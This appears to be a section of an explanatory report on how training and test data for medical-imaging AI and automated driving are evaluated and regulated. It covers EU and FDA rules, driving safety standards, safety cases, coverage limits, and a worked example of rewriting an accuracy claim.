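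*Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists, trainees and AI models on 50 scans chosen to challenge specialists. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores don't show how well the systems of late 2026 perform. The test also deliberately left out easy cases, so the 30% score doesn't estimate GPT-5's accuracy on ordinary scans.

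Small datasets can also make a model look far better than it is. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports a classifier for rare neurological diseases that made no errors on its test images. The dataset had no patient identifiers, so slices from one patient's scan may have been in both the training and test sets. If they were, the classifier might have recognised the patient instead of the disease. Datasets for common diseases can have this fault too, but with a rare disease, a few patients often supply most of the images.

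One way to get more cases is to train a single model on several rare diseases together. Alshreef warns that the combined score can then be good even when the model fails on one of the diseases, and recommends reporting results for each disease separately where possible.

Systems that work from written descriptions may need fewer examples of each disease, because they can look diseases up. DeepRare, which researchers in China presented in 2025, uses language models to search medical literature and records of similar cases. Given patients' symptoms as a list of standard terms, it ranked the right disease first in 57% of cases on average, compared with about 33% for the next-best method. This is encouraging for diseases that a doctor may never have seen, but it doesn't carry over directly to scans, where a model has to detect the abnormality before it can look anything up. The patients in such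 tests have also already been diagnosed, because otherwise nobody could check the answers. The system may be most useful for patients whose disease nobody has yet identified, and its accuracy on them could well be lower.

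## What do regulators and safety standards ask of the data?

Few hospitals can test a diagnostic model as thoroughly as the researchers in those studies did, and pedestrians can't choose which cars use the road, so both depend on rules about what a developer must show before a product is used. Some of these rules are law. Others are guidance or technical standards, which a company can ignore unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires them. As of December 2026, much of the detail about data is in voluntary documents or in laws that don't apply yet.

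### "Sufficiently representative" in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known legal requirement. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data for systems the Act classes as high-risk to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the system's purpose and the people and setting it is intended for. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people and for gaps in the data that would prevent them from complying with the Act.

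The article sets no numerical requirements and does not specify which meaning of "representative" applies. A developer could therefore defend a dataset either because its proportions match the target population or because it covers every important group.

These requirements don't bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because the technical standards meant to supply the detail were late. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists individually, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A developer that puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling new units without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2030 whose training data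 never had to satisfy Article 10.

The requirements for medical devices may also shrink. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it can limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 10. The Act mostly doesn't cover cars, but lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into vehicle law "in due course".

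The new Article 4a should make subgroup testing easier. Privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity or health, so developers often can't check how a system performs on an ethnic group. The amendment lets them use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough. They must delete the data after correcting the bias, so they may need to collect it again to check a later version.

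### American rules for medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some of its binding rules each cover a single type of device. One of these, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous. It requires a test set with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts", enough to estimate performance in each cohort with a confidence interval. A cohort is a subgroup, such as patients who also have another disease or images from a particular kind of scanner.

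A rule published in June 2026 extends this to software that measures things in scans (Code of Federal Regulations, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*). It also requires the test data to be independent of the training data and the labelling to describe the patients in the tests.

These rules are stronger than Article 10 because they require results for each subgroup. But neither sets a maximum width for the confidence interval. Nine cases without an error would still give an interval, with an error rate of up to 28%. The FDA's reviewers can reject such a small sample, but the text alone doesn't require them to. Somebody also has to decide which cohorts are important. Before a radiologist looked at the errors of the collapsed-lung model, few people would have listed patients without a chest drain as an important cohort.

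The FDA's broader advice is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which has been a draft guidance since January 2025. Finishing it was a lower priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even when final, its recommendations will not be legally binding.

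The draft is specific about data. The FDA recommends that developers:

- take test data from sites that supplied no training data, for example from at least three geographically diverse American sites;
- describe the patients by disease severity and subtype as well as by age, sex and race;
- process test images only as the product will process them in use;
- report results with confidence intervals for important subgroups, sites and types of equipment.

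The draft also warns about shortcuts, such as identifying melanomas by the ruler that often appears in photographs of them. If the test images have the same quirk as the training images, the test won't reveal that the model relies on it.

Three sites are far better than one, but they can still provide too few patients with a rare disease. If three hospitals each see 30 new patients a year with the disease, as in the earlier example, they would have 90 after a year. A model that missed none of them could still miss up to 3.3% of patients in general. For diseases with even fewer examples, the draft sensibly suggests that developers could state in the labelling that the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of the disease. This would help a doctor decide how far to trust the model when it suggests that diagnosis.

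The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer describes future changes to a model, and how it will test them, before making them. These plans matter for rare cases because a new version can get cases wrong that the old one handled correctly.

### What developers disclose

Joseph Alderman and colleagues published the STANDING Together recommendations on health data in 2024, after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them. A dataset's documentation should state which groups of people are in it, which are missing and why, and how the creators recorded attributes such as ethnicity. Users should identify the groups at risk of worse results and report performance for them. The recommendations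 are voluntary, and a developer can follow them without collecting data from more patients.

Public records of American devices fall well short of this. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared from 2015 to 2020. Only 17 of the summaries mentioned looking at performance in demographic subgroups. For 59 devices the summary didn't give the number of patients in the test, and the median for the others was 300. A group that made up 5% of a 300-patient test would have 15 people. Even if a device made no errors on those 15, its error rate for the group could still be as high as 18%, the one-sided 95% confidence limit.

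Later reviews found similar gaps. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found that, in documents for 692 devices, 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of test participants and 18.4% reported their ages. Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 devices. Of the 505 with a reported clinical performance study, 29% had results by sex and 23% addressed age groups.

The FDA also sees confidential documents, so a device's maker may have done an analysis even if the public summary leaves out the figures. Doctors and hospitals see only what is public, so without those figures they can't tell a device that works equally well for everyone from one whose maker never checked.

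### What a driverless car needs before it goes on the road

Vehicle law differs more between countries than medical law does.

| Place | Before deployment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The government doesn't approve the driving software in advance | Binding; NHTSA can demand crash reports and order recalls |
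| California | Permits for driverless testing and for deployment, and separate permission to carry paying passengers | Binding |
| European Union | Type approval, in which an authority reviews the safety evidence and tests the vehicle | Binding since 2022 for fully automated vehicles |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" | Act passed; the government plans full operation in the second half of 2027 |
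| United Nations | Approval under Regulation 157 for automated lane keeping, including an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety | Binding in countries that apply it, which don't include the United States |

None of these rules sets a minimum number of wheelchair users, work zones or school buses for a test set. They mostly concern how the whole vehicle behaves and how the company manages risk. A broader, more recently drafted UN regulation on automated driving also requires the manufacturer to present a safety case.

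The European rules give an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation for a new system. By the rule of three, showing from driving alone that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. The authority therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as simulation, track tests and the manufacturer's argument.

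A careful and competent driver stops for a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, so a car that fails to do so falls below the British standard in that situation, even if it has far fewer crashes overall. Officials will have to decide how much weight to give such a failure against a good average.

### The voluntary driving standards

Three technical standards provide some of the detail. Companies follow them by choice, although regulators and courts may treat compliance as a sign of good practice.

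The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera and its software fail to recognise a pedestrian. It sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to find unknown hazardous situations and make the known ones safe. Clause 11 requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to keep monitoring once the cars are on the road (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*). Monitoring can show that the earlier risk estimate was wrong or that road conditions have changed.

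Nobody can list unknown situations, so the evidence for clause 11 has to be indirect. The Good–Turing estimate gives some idea of how often such situations will occur, but the developer still has to argue that the car usually handles them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, treats a machine-learning dataset as an engineered part with a life cycle. Developers write down what the data must contain, build the dataset, check it against those requirements and maintain it as conditions change. Writing down the requirements would help with a problem seen in ImageNet, where nobody noticed that some kinds of case were missing because nobody had listed which kinds the dataset needed.

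UL 4600, first published in 2020 by an American standards organisation, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should address, including unusual road users and gaps in training data. It does not set a required mileage or a pass mark. Koopman, who led the drafting, has consistently argued that miles alone are poor evidence. The approach is flexible, but it depends on assessors who can spot a weak argument.

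### How a safety case connects data to a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this shuttle will not hit pedestrians on its route more often than a careful driver would". The developers break this into smaller claims, such as that the software detects pedestrians in time, that the planner responds correctly, and that the brakes work. A test result supports the detection claim only if there is reason to expect similar performance on the road.

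Abrecht and colleagues, four engineers at Bosch, a German supplier of car parts, list 14 "safety concerns" about neural networks. They group these by source: the open world, the data, the nature of the networks, and the way engineers evaluate them. They also trace how a concern becomes a danger, for example when a car meets a new kind of stop sign.

1. The safety concern is that the training data had no similar signs.
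2. The concern leaves the network with a weakness, which does no harm until the car meets such a sign.
3. The sign triggers the weakness, and the network fails to recognise it.
4. The car doesn't stop.

If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also means stop, the chain breaks at the last step without harm. The chain also shows why engineers need to find the source of an error. A sticker designed to fool the network can also make a car miss a stop sign, but adding examples of new signs to the training data won't fix that, while a second type of sensor might.

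Some of the concerns are about the validity of the test itself. If two nearly identical frames of one video end up in the training set and the test set, the test score will be too high. Splitting street scenes from one neighbourhood between the two sets can have the same effect. The Cityscapes dataset of street scenes avoids this by keeping all the images from any one city in the same part.

Average scores are also a problem because they count every error equally. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Safety engineers usually define risk as how often something happens multiplied by how bad it is. A situation that is a hundred times rarer than another but a hundred times more harmful therefore adds the same risk and deserves as much attention in the safety case.

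Two networks with the same score can have quite different weaknesses, so a developer who retrains a network and gets the same score as before can't assume that the old safety case still holds.

### Why coverage is never complete

The number of combinations of conditions in an operational design domain grows too fast for developers to check coverage by testing every one. Suppose they describe each scene by ten properties, such as weather, light, road layout and speed limit, and each property has five possible values. There are then 5^10 combinations, or about 9.8 million. Testing each one 300 times, enough to show a failure rate below 1% if there are no failures, would take 2.9 billion tests. An eleventh property with five values would multiply this by five.

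A common compromise is to cover every pair of values instead. Ten properties form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Since one scene covers 45 of them, testing each combination 300 times could take as few as 7,500 scenes. This method would have included scenes with both standing water and a high speed limit, the combination in Waymo's flood recall, if both were on the list. It can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

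No method of combining listed properties covers something that nobody listed, such as the electric scooters missing from older street photographs. According to Abrecht and colleagues, a detector trained on those photographs would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, although a scooter moves much faster than someone on foot. They also argue that a complete description is practically impossible. A written list can include "pedestrian, rain, dusk", but not every coat colour or reflection on a wet road, and a network that works from pixels may react to any of them. They recommend recording in many real situations so that the data include details nobody specified.

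Developers still need to know which of the listed situations their data contain. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, describe a tool for this from Stanford University and the delivery-robot and self-driving company Nuro. It uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human driving, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The process has four steps:

1. Software cuts the recordings into scenes of about ten seconds in which something interesting happened, judging by signs such as hard braking.
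2. People label a small number of scenes, marking which conflicts occur in each.
3. The researchers use these labels to adjust a large model that understands images and text, and have it label many more scenes.
4. They train a small, cheap model to reproduce the large model's labels from data that the car's software has already computed.

The result shows which kinds of conflict are scarce in a dataset, but not whether the car handled them well. The 95 types come from human driving, so they are a poor guide to mistakes made mainly by automated cars, such as driving round a stopped school bus to get out of its way. The first step may also skip a scene if the car fails to notice a hazard and doesn't brake.

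Labelling errors matter most for the rarest types. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conflict occurs in 100 of 100,000 scenes, and that the labelling tool finds 90% of them but wrongly reports the conflict in 1% of the other scenes. It would report 1,089 examples, 999 of them wrong, and the developers would think they had more than ten times as many examples as they really had. Before relying on the count for a rare type, they should have people check a sample of the scenes the tool reported.

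### Improving the claim "the system is 98% accurate"

Suppose a company sells software for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and advertises it as 98% accurate. The figures in this example are invented.

The first missing detail is the population tested. The company explains that it used 10,000 X-rays of adults, taken one after another over a year in the emergency departments of four hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these, 200 showed a collapsed lung. The 98% now looks much less impressive, because a program that always answered "no collapsed lung" would also be right on 9,800 of the 10,000. The software found 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs and wrongly flagged 180 of the other 9,800 X-rays, so half of its alarms were false.

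The company then states the conditions (X-ray machines from three named makers and patients aged 18 or over) and breaks down the results.

| Collapsed lungs | Cases | Found | Miss rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 180 | 14% |
| With a chest drain | 40 | 39 | 11% |
| Without a chest drain | 160 | 141 | 17% |
| Trapped air pressing on the heart (some of those without a drain) | 12 | 12 | 22% |

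The last row has the best score and the weakest evidence. It is also the most dangerous form of the condition.

The hospitals had actually taken 10,600 X-rays, but the software excluded 600 of them because of poor quality, and 30 of those showed a collapsed lung. Of all 230 patients with a collapsed lung, the software flagged 180, or 78%. Whether the other figures are acceptable depends on what happens to the excluded images. Patients lose little if these go straight to a radiologist, but some could come to harm if they join the back of the queue.

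The software will also receive images unlike any in its training data, such as an X-ray of a child or of someone with one lung. Its confidence score is a weak safeguard. Abrecht and colleagues note that the usual scores assume every input belongs to one of a fixed set of classes, so an unfamiliar image can get a confident answer. The company therefore tests the software on 300 images of kinds it should refuse. The software refuses 270 and answers 30.

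Finally, the company needs a plan for monitoring the software after release. Radiologists read every X-ray anyway, so the hospitals can count the misses, and they agree to stop using the software if it misses 20 or more in any batch of 100 untreated collapsed lungs. A batch has about a 1.5% chance of causing a false alarm if the true miss rate is still 12%, and about an 85% chance of reaching the limit if the rate has doubled to 24%. Four hospitals would need seven and a half months to collect 100 such cases, but 40 hospitals pooling their counts would need about three weeks.

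The company can now defend this claim:

> The software found 141 of the 160 untreated collapsed lungs it assessed in adults X-rayed at four emergency departments that supplied no training data. Its true miss rate could be as high as 17%. It found all 12 cases with air pressing on the heart, but 12 cases are too few to rule out missing one in five. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of other X-rays. It gave no result for 6% of all X-rays, including 30 that showed a collapsed lung. X-rays without a result go straight to a radiologist. The software is not for children, and in a separate test it gave a result for 10% of the unsuitable images. Radiologists read every X-ray, and hospitals will stop using the software if it misses 20 of any 100 untreated cases.

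This is harder to put in an advertisement, but a hospital can use it to decide whether the software would help. Most of the added detail came from counting cases the company already had.

### Could strict rules cost lives?

If a system is already safer than current practice, each month of delay to collect more evidence allows harm that the system would have prevented. Waymo's cars have had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, keeping a fleet that drives two million miles a week off the road for ten weeks would lead to about 62 more injury crashes. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of its scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over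 several decades.

The objection is serious, but it depends on our knowing that the system is safer. We know this about Waymo largely because its cars have already driven many millions of miles. Before launch, it can be hard to tell whether a system will save lives. Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed far better in its developer's figures than it did at Michigan.

Some of these demands also take much longer to meet than others. Publishing subgroup counts and exclusions from a finished test takes days, while finding another 300 patients with a rare condition can take years. A regulator can insist on the counts and exclusions immediately and be more flexible about the additional patients, for example by approving a system for adults while its maker collects data on children.

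The FDA is considering a trade of this kind for medical devices based on generative AI. In August, it asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warned that rules poorly calibrated "in either direction" could keep useful tools from patients.

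Monitoring can replace testing before release only if it collects evidence fast enough. For ordinary collapsed lungs, 40 hospitals would notice a serious decline within weeks. But four hospitals together see only 12 cases a year of the form that presses on the heart, so 40 hospitals would take two and a half years to see 300. Until then, patients with that form would depend on the radiologist to catch whatever the software missed.
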